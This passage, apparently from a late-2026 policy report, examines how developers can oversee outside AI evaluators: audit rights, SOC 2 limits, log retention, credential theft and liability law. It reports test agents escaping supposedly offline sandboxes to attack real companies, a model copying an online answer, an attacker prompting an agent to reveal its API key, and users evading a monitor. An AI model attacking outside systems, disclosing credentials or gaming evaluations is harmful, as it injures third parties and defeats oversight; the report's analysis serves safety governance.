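The evaluator produces the run records, so the developer needs a way to check them. A contract can provide this through an audit right, which EU law already requires in some financial companies' technology contracts. The developer could use its audit right before the first test, during testing and after an incident.

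#### Before the engagement

An inspection should use the environment that the evaluator will use for the test, because a demonstration copy may have different settings. The developer can watch the connection tests and try the alarm and shutdown. It can also check for the measures in *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance from November, which recommends working out how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and testing emergency shutdown procedures. An inspector could ask the evaluator to revoke a credential and time how long the credential keeps working.

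The developer can also test the record-keeping. It can make up a defect, such as "version 12 left one machine online", and ask the evaluator to list the trial runs that would have been affected. If the evaluator needs a week to do this for ten trial runs, it will struggle with thousands of real ones.

#### Configuration and logs

Once testing begins, the developer should be able to read the network rules for its own runs. It should also get a copy of the network logs as the evaluator's equipment produces them, so that nobody can destroy the only copy, by accident or on purpose. The evaluator should withhold the solutions to the challenges, because the developer doesn't need them and training its next model on them would make the challenges useless.

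#### Outside auditors

The developer may lack the time or skill to inspect every evaluator, and an evaluator may not want a customer's engineers on its network. An independent auditor can do the inspection for both sides. The US agencies also recommend outside auditors and, according to The Vanguard USA, want those auditors to assess controls, monitoring and methods for detecting incidents.

The auditor should try to break the controls as well as read about them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several novel vulnerabilities. A METR employee had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Both exercises examined developers, but an auditor could do the same at a testing firm.

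### What a SOC 2 report shows

Companies often ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. METR, for example, has what it calls a SOC 2 Type I certification.

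Such a report can provide useful evidence that a company closes former employees' accounts, requires engineers to get approval before changing important systems, and makes somebody responsible for responding to alerts. These practices make it less likely that someone will steal a developer's API key from the evaluator.

The examination report provides much less information about whether a sandbox is offline. The company being examined writes the system description, which may leave out test machines that exist for only a few hours. The criteria also focus on the company's commitments to its customers rather than on harm to outsiders, such as someone whose website an agent attacks. A control can even work as designed and fail to prevent the fault. For example, if a second engineer must approve every firewall change, two engineers can follow that rule and approve the wrong change.

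Auditors also usually examine samples. If one environment in a hundred has an open connection and an auditor tests 25 chosen at random, there is a 78% chance that the auditor will find no open connections. A Type I report, which covers the design of the controls, wouldn't require even this test.

A developer that receives a SOC 2 report should therefore read the description of the system, any exceptions the auditor found, and the list of controls that customers are expected to carry out themselves. To check containment, the developer could order an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which an accountant performs specific checks and reports the results without an overall opinion. The checks could include comparing the records of 50 past runs with the saved configurations and repeating the connection tests. The accountant would need technical help, but the developer would learn something about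 the environment itself.

### How long to keep the evidence

Records are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the problem. TechRadar's opinion piece describes several kinds of delay. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm its May incidents, though it had learned of them well before then. An evaluator that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had only six days left to examine those from the Australian breach when OpenAI gave notice.

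Anthropic found the January incident in August, so even a 180-day retention period would have been too short. A year seems a sensible minimum for transcripts and network logs. Run records are small enough to keep for several years. When anyone reports a defect, the evaluator should stop deleting evidence from the affected runs until the investigation ends.

The evaluator should also keep a working copy of each version of the environment so that investigators can repeat what the agent did. The US agencies recommend preserving environments and model weights to the extent an investigation needs them. Good records can reveal a lot about an agent's actions. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the break-in at its systems, according to SC Media.

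Keeping everything for a long time is bad for the victims, because Opus 4.7's transcripts contain people's email addresses and chat histories from a company that never agreed to be tested. The contract should restrict who can read such material and set a deadline for deleting it.

### What the evaluator can demand

An evaluator needs some of the same rights against the developer. It can't see whether the developer has turned on web search on its own servers or replaced the model with a newer version halfway through a test, so the developer should fill in and sign the model and safeguard fields of the run record.

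If the developer holds the transcripts, the evaluator needs the relevant ones after an incident so that it can match the model's commands to its own network logs. Irregular wants a framework for sharing such evidence, and that framework should include a deadline. A developer that is still deciding what to tell the public may be reluctant to hand over transcripts, and in the meantime a fault they would reveal could still expose other customers.

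### Keeping rival customers' secrets

An evaluator's customers compete with one another, and the evaluator's logs may show when a customer is about to release a model and what the model can do. The SC Media commentary doesn't call for evaluators to disclose other customers' confidential information. To answer a mapping request from one customer, the evaluator only has to search that customer's records. An outside auditor can check the shared infrastructure and report to each customer on that customer's runs.

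Evaluators already have ways to keep such information apart. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

The notice can still reveal confidential information about another customer. If an evaluator has four customers and tells customer A that it found a fault "during another customer's pre-release test", A learns that one of three competitors has a new model nearly ready. The evaluator can avoid this by describing the fault and the dates it affected A, and leaving out how it was discovered.

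### The cost for small evaluators

Customers' inspections could take up a lot of a small firm's time. Suppose a firm has eight customers, each inspects it four times a year, and each inspection takes ten days of staff time. That comes to 320 working days a year, more than one full-time employee can work. If the customers instead accept one auditor's report each quarter, the total falls to 40 days, though the auditor also charges a fee.

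Run records take little work once the harness produces them automatically, but building that software takes time, and a university group that runs a few hundred tests may not have an engineer to spare. Contract terms can vary with how dangerous the tests are. For example, full audit rights could apply only to the high-risk tests covered by Anthropic's requirements for its partners. A small group could also use an environment that another organisation maintains and audits, although any mistake in it would then affect more people.

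The requirements may be too demanding for small firms, which would leave developers with fewer outside testers. Developers could pay for the record-keeping software and publish it for anyone to use. That would probably be a better way to help small evaluators than lowering the standards, because a small firm with a badly isolated network can do as much harm to outsiders as a large one.

### Does an audit right weaken the tester's independence?

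A developer could misuse the right to inspect its tester's security. If it expected a damaging report, it could demand a new inspection, find a minor fault and cut off the tester's access until after the model's release. To avoid this, the tester might soften its findings without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

Even without audit rights, developers can largely choose who tests their models. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation takes no compensation for its evaluation work, but it has received access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Audit rights would still add to developers' power by giving them a respectable reason to shut out testers they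 dislike.

The contract can keep decisions about the environment's security separate from the test results. Both sides should agree on a security standard before testing begins, and an outside auditor should decide whether the evaluator meets it. The developer must be able to suspend access immediately if it finds an open connection, since waiting could harm somebody. But it should have to give its reason in writing and restore access once the auditor confirms the repair. The evaluator should be free to publish that access was suspended, and it should keep its right to publish findings after the contract ends.

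The developer's inspectors also shouldn't see draft findings. If they don't know how the model scored, they have less opportunity to use a firewall repair to press for a more favorable report.

An evaluator's independence depends more on publication rights than on inspection rights. Reuters reported in October (via CNA) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. An evaluator can let a developer inspect every network rule and remain independent, as long as the developer has no say in the conclusions.

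### METR's agreement with Anthropic

If the parties don't agree on access beforehand, they have to negotiate it after an incident, when the company holds the evidence and can refuse. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the August report on the Hugging Face break-in, considered OpenAI's terms far too restrictive. The reader wanted access comparable to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. METR has also long wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* calls for them and describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots.

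Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four Claude incidents is more generous than what OpenAI allowed. Anthropic says METR has wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

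These terms come from Anthropic, and METR doesn't appear to have published its own account of them. But METR had already said that investigators in such cases should be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In its summary, Anthropic mentions transcripts and staff but not running the models. Without running them, METR couldn't repeat the replay experiments behind much of Anthropic's assessment. METR also asked developers in October to allow private interviews, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary whether these would be private.

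Eight weeks is a fair start. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and its study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express. But an extension needs Anthropic's consent, so METR is relying on a stated intention to extend. It would be safer to let METR extend the agreement without that consent, up to a fixed limit. If the eight weeks began in September, they ended by late November, and neither side appears to have announced an extension.

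Anthropic's summary also leaves out who controls publication. METR's other work with Anthropic shows how much this can vary.

| METR's work | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of the August risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
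| Embedded evaluation | No veto, and only narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Began in October |
| Investigation of the four incidents | Not stated in Anthropic's summary | No report as of early December |

Anthropic had the broadest power over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but didn't use it, and they made only minor changes after its feedback. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially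 sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

That reason applies to only part of the incident investigation. A list of the commands a model used to break into a website reveals little about how Anthropic builds models, and Anthropic has already published one of the transcripts. An explanation of why the model behaved that way might have to describe its training, which Anthropic has more reason to keep secret. The redactions could therefore hide the cause of the model's behavior, which Anthropic's own investigation failed to explain.

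Anthropic also can't give METR access to machines that belong to Irregular. METR can read the prompts and what the models did, but Irregular's configuration records are the best evidence of which network setting was wrong and for how long. To see them, METR needs either Irregular's cooperation or an audit right in Anthropic's contract that extends to investigators Anthropic appoints. Future testing contracts could include this audit right when they are signed.

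## What else can fail at an outside tester?

Even if the model being tested attacks no one, an evaluator with a perfectly sealed network can still report a wrong score or let someone steal access to a developer's model.

### What a thief could take

Evaluators hold credentials for models that the public can't use. A thief with an API key to an unreleased model could use the model for real attacks until somebody revoked the key. A rival developer could send the model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers.

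An evaluator's safeguard settings can be more useful to a criminal than its early access to models. If a developer switches off the classifiers for an evaluator's account, anyone who breaks into that account can also use the model without them. A criminal using the model to hack into a hospital would probably trigger a classifier with an ordinary customer's key, but not with the evaluator's.

The transcript of a successful run contains the commands that worked, so a thief who steals it may not need the model. The developer also can't revoke a stolen transcript as it could a stolen key. Attacks on a fictional company are mostly useless elsewhere, but if the challenge runs real software and the model finds an unknown flaw in it, the transcript shows how to attack anyone who uses that software.

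METR puts transcripts from private models in the same category as the keys to those models. Its most sensitive category includes release dates, training methods and developers' internal incidents. This information could help a competitor or an investor, and METR (2026) warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge of the topic.

### How METR lost a key

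The METR theft shows how this can happen at a careful organisation. In March 2026, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server that held one of METR's API keys for public models. The server was meant to be reachable from the internet, but only with a Google login. A flaw in the app, which an AI had written, silently disabled the login requirement.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents. The attacker then prompted an agent on the server to reveal its API key and set up a way to log in again. The attacker used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks.

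METR didn't notice at first, partly because heavy, erratic usage is normal for an evaluator and its staff were used to strange errors from pre-release models. Some users also couldn't see rate-limited requests on its dashboard. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill and no natural ceiling on spending. An ordinary company would probably have noticed a bill of this size sooner.

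In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models targeted METR. They used agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database wasn't supposed to contain sensitive results, but somebody had put some there by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had briefly probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

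METR's strictest protections covered neither the stolen key nor the misplaced results. METR had deliberately protected public-model keys less so that researchers could work more easily. That is reasonable, since losing one mostly costs money. The database mistake is more worrying for developers because information barriers work only if people put each file on the correct side.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

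Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a leak of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. It reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

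To use Mythos, the group needed its address and permission to use Anthropic's models. According to the Bloomberg passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member already had permission through a company where they had done contract work "evaluating Anthropic's AI models". The group guessed the address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models.

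Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another supplier, Delve. The article overstates Mercor's part by blaming the breach for the access to Mythos. Mercor's data helped the group find the model, but they were able to use it because of the contractor's permission.

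Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

It is unclear whether the vendor was an external evaluator. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons, and "evaluating" could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities or grading its answers during training. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models, which fits the second meaning slightly better. Mercor's training work doesn't make it an external evaluator, and LiteLLM is a software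 tool. The case is therefore evidence about supplier access in general and shouldn't count against any particular testing firm.

The breach is still useful evidence, because external evaluators also employ contractors and hold permissions for unreleased models. The source told Bloomberg that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, a permission granted for one job apparently also worked for unrelated models. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

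The group also built simple websites and avoided asking the model for help with hacking, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. A monitor that checks only for dangerous prompts would miss users like these, so the developer also needs to check who is using the model and whether their job requires it.

### Making stolen access less useful

An evaluator can't guarantee that nobody will steal a key, so the developer should issue keys that are of little use to a thief.

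#### Short-lived keys

A key that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works for months. METR has shortened the lifetime of its credentials since the theft. But a short lifetime helps only if the thief can't get the next key. METR's attacker could log back in to the server, and could have collected each new key as it arrived. The system that issues keys should therefore run on a separate machine that the agents and most staff can't reach.

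#### Access only from the test environment

The developer can refuse requests that don't come from the evaluator's approved network addresses. A thief who copied the key to another computer then couldn't use it there. This rule would also have caught the mistake that led to the theft from METR, because the key wouldn't have worked on the researcher's personal server. It wouldn't stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the approved network.

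#### A separate account for each engagement

Each account should cover one job, with a named model, agreed safeguard settings, a list of people and an end date. Guessing another model's address wouldn't have helped the contractor in the Mythos case if their account had been limited this way. Separate accounts also make theft easier to notice. An evaluator that expects a job to cost $40,000 can set an alarm at $50,000, and any use after the end date is suspicious.

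#### Limits on what staff can see

METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation generate or read the model's outputs, and its systems check authorisation for every request. It makes a separate private copy of its code for each evaluation, so colleagues on other projects can't learn about the model from changes to the software. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, and most services accept only approved devices. If nobody resolves a security alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it. METR gets regular feedback from outside experts and carries out security tests and audits at least once a year.

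METR also trains each new employee with mock questioning, because people can leak secrets in conversation. Its policy warns that even saying "we don't have access to that model" gives something away, because if the employee then refuses to answer about the next model, the refusal would suggest that METR has access to it.

METR published this approach in February, a month before the theft. The measures seem to have protected its most sensitive information, but they didn't stop a researcher from putting a less sensitive key on a personal server. METR has since tightened its rules on using outside machines, added spending alerts where possible and moved its public applications to a separate environment.

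#### Protecting transcripts

Investigators may need transcripts a year after a test, but few people need them daily. The evaluator can encrypt old transcripts, move them to storage that its everyday accounts can't open, and record each time somebody reads one. It should also revoke any working credentials that appear in them. If a model finds a new flaw in real software, the evaluator should report it to the software's maintainers, because the attack in the transcript is much less useful once users install a fix.

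### How a faulty environment changes a score

The harness usually records "no flag" both when an agent can't reach its target and when it isn't good enough to succeed. The early Opus 4.6 and the research model both lost access to their targets mid-run. If the evaluator counts such runs as failures, the model looks weaker than it is.

Unintended internet access can inflate an agent's score. The agent might find a published solution, as Kimi K3 did, or download a tool that the designers had left out on purpose. The harness then receives a correct flag and records a success.

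Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that succeeds in at least half of 200 runs. The figures below are invented.

| | Score in a working environment | Fault | Reported score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 108 of 200 (54%) | Target unreachable in 30 runs, 16 of which would have succeeded | 92 of 200 (46%) | Released without the stronger safeguards |
| Model B | 90 of 200 (45%) | Internet open in 40 runs, and the agent copied the answer in 11 that would have failed | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | Released with safeguards it didn't need |

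The error with Model A is more dangerous, because the public gets a capable model with weak protection. It also doesn't take a large fault to cause this error, since about 15 unreachable targets, spread evenly over easy and hard runs, would bring Model A's score below half.

More runs wouldn't fix this. With 200 runs, even a correct score of 54% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a developer this close to the threshold would sensibly ask for more. But 2,000 runs with the same fault would give a score of about 46% with a margin of only 2 points, which would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

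The effect also depends on how the evaluator scores the test. Some evaluators want to know whether a model can solve a challenge at all, so they count it as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A few unreachable targets then matter little, because the model can still succeed on another attempt. Accidental internet access matters much more. If a model can't solve a challenge offline but has a 5% chance per attempt of finding the answer online, it has a 40% chance of getting credit after ten attempts.

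A baseline model can help detect faults in the test environment. If an older model usually solves 40% of the challenges and suddenly solves 34%, the environment may have changed. But a weaker model may give up before reaching a fault that appears late in a run, such as the research model's target shutting down after 24 hours. A normal baseline score therefore doesn't replace checking that each challenge is solvable.

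### Correcting the results from Irregular's tests

It is not yet known whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google has re-scored or withdrawn any results from the affected Irregular evaluations. The size of any correction is hard to estimate from the known break-ins. Anthropic's seven runs are a tiny share of its cyber evaluation runs, so removing them would barely change an overall average. But four of the seven were attempts at the same challenge, and removing those could change that challenge's score a lot if Irregular ran it only ten or twenty times.

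A correction that starts from the break-ins could also miss other affected runs. An agent could have looked up an answer on a public website without attacking anyone, and no count of incidents would include that run. A proper correction would start with all runs that had internet access and, separately, all runs whose targets failed.

For Model A, the evaluator could drop the 30 broken runs and get 92 out of 170, which is 54% again. This works only because the fault affected easy and hard runs about equally. If targets shut down after 24 hours, most of the broken runs will be ones where the model was struggling, and dropping them would make the model look too strong. In that case, the evaluator could report how many challenges the model solved within 24 hours, or repeat the runs with a target that stays online.

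Successful runs need the same scrutiny as failures. A developer that wants to show off its model has a reason to look for broken targets among the failures and leave the lucky successes alone, while one that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to do the reverse. The developer and the testing firm can avoid both problems by agreeing on what makes a run invalid before they look at the scores.

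Repeating the runs gives the clearest answer, but only if the developer still has the same version of the model. For a model already on sale, newer tests may be a better guide to the safeguards it needs. If the model's system card cites the old score, or researchers use it to measure how quickly models are improving, the developer should still publish the corrected score beside the original.

The evaluator should keep the invalid transcripts because they may help researchers study the model's behavior. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Irregular's faulty environment accidentally created one.

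## Who is liable for the damage, and do any rules cover testers' infrastructure?

An organisation that a model broke into during Irregular's tests could try to sue Irregular, the model's developer or both. No such claim or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them, but none of the four answered.

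Most lawyers who have published analyses wrote about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, but much of their reasoning also applies to an outside tester. In both cases, people ordered a hacking exercise against one set of machines and an agent attacked a different set.

### Hacking laws look for a person's intention

One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Irregular meant the agents to break into its own simulated machines, which it could authorise, but the agents then entered other machines without their owners' authorisation. Because a court can't convict an agent, a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company intended the access that actually happened.

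Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecutor could use a part of the Act that covers recklessness, arguing that it is reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks. But this part still requires intentional access, since it applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The argument also looks weaker against Irregular and Anthropic, which say they believed the environment was offline, than against OpenAI, which knew its sandbox had one link to the outside.

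Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. The worm spread further than he expected and disabled computers across the country, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, though he didn't mean to damage them, whereas Irregular's customers had ordered an exercise that was supposed to stay inside the firm's network.

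A company can't escape liability under the Act by deliberately avoiding finding out what its agents do, because the doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court treat it as if it knew. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies this doctrine to three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack a stranger, the agent is the user's tool. If the user gives a capable agent vague instructions, liability depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable. The hardest case to prosecute is one where the agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated.

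The Irregular tests fall somewhere between the last two. A break-in was easier to foresee because the model was instructed to hack, the prompts set no limits on where it could look, and the safeguards were off. But failing to check a network is different from deliberately avoiding the answer. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings could change the analysis, so a company that repeated the mistake after July 2026 would be in a worse position.

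An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't change what a prosecutor must prove. Cohen and colleagues say no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA. They usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year and sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. They can't use the CFAA to sue over the negligent design or manufacture of software, which rules out one obvious claim against a developer.

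The closest civil case so far is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI browser that shopped on customers' behalf. A court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, although the order was on hold pending an appeal in July. The judge applied ordinary rules on computer access to an agent. But Amazon had told Perplexity to stop and says the access continued, whereas nobody had warned Irregular or its customers about the open connection before Anthropic found it.

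### The same problem in British law

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, but the access they intend must be unauthorised, and they must know that it is. A tester who intends an agent to attack only the tester's own machines doesn't meet either condition.

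Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, or that a person does while reckless about whether they will impair one. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with two for section 1. Section 3 could matter in a case like the one involving Opus 4.7, where the victim's servers stopped responding, if the case had enough connection with Britain. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, so the section might cover someone who sets an agent loose, but only if they know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that recklessness here concerns the harm from an act somebody intended, and doesn't seem to cover an attack that the operator didn't know about.

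The Act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that somebody will probably use it for computer misuse. A developer that gives a tester a model with its classifiers off for a sealed exercise wouldn't normally believe that.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real cyber harm. Such a broad offence could deter the testers who find dangerous capabilities before release. A narrower duty to verify containment, enforced with fines, would probably do more good because companies would know in advance what they had to do.

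### Could a victim sue for negligence?

Negligence fits these incidents better because the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody meant to attack. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss. According to Lawfare, a company owes the general duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. A website owner who had never heard of Irregular could therefore have a claim.

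The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because the general duty mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. When a company suffers a break-in, its losses are mostly the cost of investigators, staff time and lost business, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses like these. Some courts might count deleted data as damaged property. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty to cover economic loss when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

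American courts often decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose each run in a batch of 5,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, and an average incident costs its victim $100,000. The expected damage is $50,000. Connection tests that need 28 hours of machine time would cost $280 at $10 an hour. Even if writing them took $20,000 of an engineer's time, the tests would be worth having for the first batch, so in this example it would be hard to defend leaving them out.

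The evaluator seems easier to hold liable because it ran the network, but the developer asked for the test, switched off the classifiers, wrote that the model was offline and kept transcripts showing otherwise. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses harm that nobody intended. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports its conclusion that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A developer that commissions a hacking test is much closer to the harm than one whose customer misuses a released product. The statement isn't legally binding, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

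A company probably can't escape liability by blaming the model. A California law generally stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. In England, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without knowing about it, but the law firm HSF Kramer says nobody has tested whether the same rule covers an AI agent.

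Victims would have an easier case under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. The EU's new product liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim for defective software. But it compensates individuals for harm from products on the market, so it would be of little use to a company attacked by an unreleased model.

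Liability is also hard to prove. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the harm may hold the main record of what happened, and may not look at it until something else prompts a search. A victim might know only that somebody logged in with a weak password. It could ask a court to order disclosure of the transcripts, but only after learning whom to sue.

The victim may also have legal duties. If the break-in exposed personal data covered by UK or EU law, the victim generally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The regulator could then ask why the victim's passwords were so weak. If the victim was careless, it may share some of the blame, though it didn't choose to take part in the test.

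### How a contract divides the bill

According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, contracts will probably remain the main way to allocate AI risks between businesses, with negligence law covering what they leave out. A contract between a developer and an evaluator only determines which of them pays, and doesn't bind the people whose systems an agent attacks.

Suppose a court awards a victim $2 million and finds the evaluator 60% responsible and the developer 40%. In places where each defendant is liable for the whole sum, the victim can collect all of it from the developer, which would then normally recover $1.2 million from the evaluator. But if their contract caps the evaluator's liability at $300,000, the developer recovers only that amount and bears the remaining $1.7 million, or 85% of the award.

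A low liability cap is understandable for a firm with 50 employees, since a single large claim could close it, but it also weakens the firm's financial reason to check its network. Unlimited liability would give the firm a strong reason to check, though the firm might be unable to pay. The better solution is probably a cap backed by insurance and high enough to cover a realistic break-in, with the developer paying anything above it.

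Liability in the contract should also follow the division of duties proposed earlier. An evaluator that owns the network policy should normally pay for damage caused by a fault in that policy, and the developer should pay if it wrongly changes the model's safeguards. Anthropic's willingness to treat the fixes as its own job isn't a promise to pay, so it doesn't settle who is liable.

### Does the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry reach testers?

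The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI developers over incidents involving their agents. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers at least one outside evaluator, METR.

The inquiry may include METR because of its work after the incidents. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) says both developers had used METR to analyse safety incidents. METR didn't host the tests at Irregular. Most non-profits also fall outside the FTC's enforcement powers, so METR may be more useful as a witness than as a target.

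On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, quotes a source who said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. Irregular could be one of them, but none of these reports names it. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November, it had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and no later action appears to be public.

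The legal basis is probably Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* suggests that a developer might act unfairly by failing to adequately contain an agent that could cause foreseeable harm, or deceptively by exaggerating its safeguards. A deception claim fits testers less well than developers because testers make few promises to the public, but an unfairness claim could fit a tester whose agent exposed people's private data.

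The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI developers should be liable. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he rejects the idea that agents "break loose" and says reviews of the records show them carrying out their instructions. He is partly right about the Irregular tests, where the models had instructions to hack something. But nobody told Opus 4.7 to attack a real company, and the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to stop.

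Ferguson may also have to meet a standard he once argued for. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls Ferguson's dissent two years earlier in a case about Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid. A stranger couldn't have avoided being part of Irregular's test, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

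Axios reported in August that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face. A group of states filed a separate lawsuit in October over ChatGPT's safety for its users. In Britain, Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, about its own incident. No prosecution appears to have followed.

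### What the rules on outside evaluation cover

Several laws, bills and voluntary agreements encourage or require outside scrutiny of AI developers, but they focus much more on the developers than on the machines evaluators use.

| Measure | Outside testing or audit | Security of the evaluator's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories commit to independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Evaluators need suitable information security, but the Code sets no containment test |
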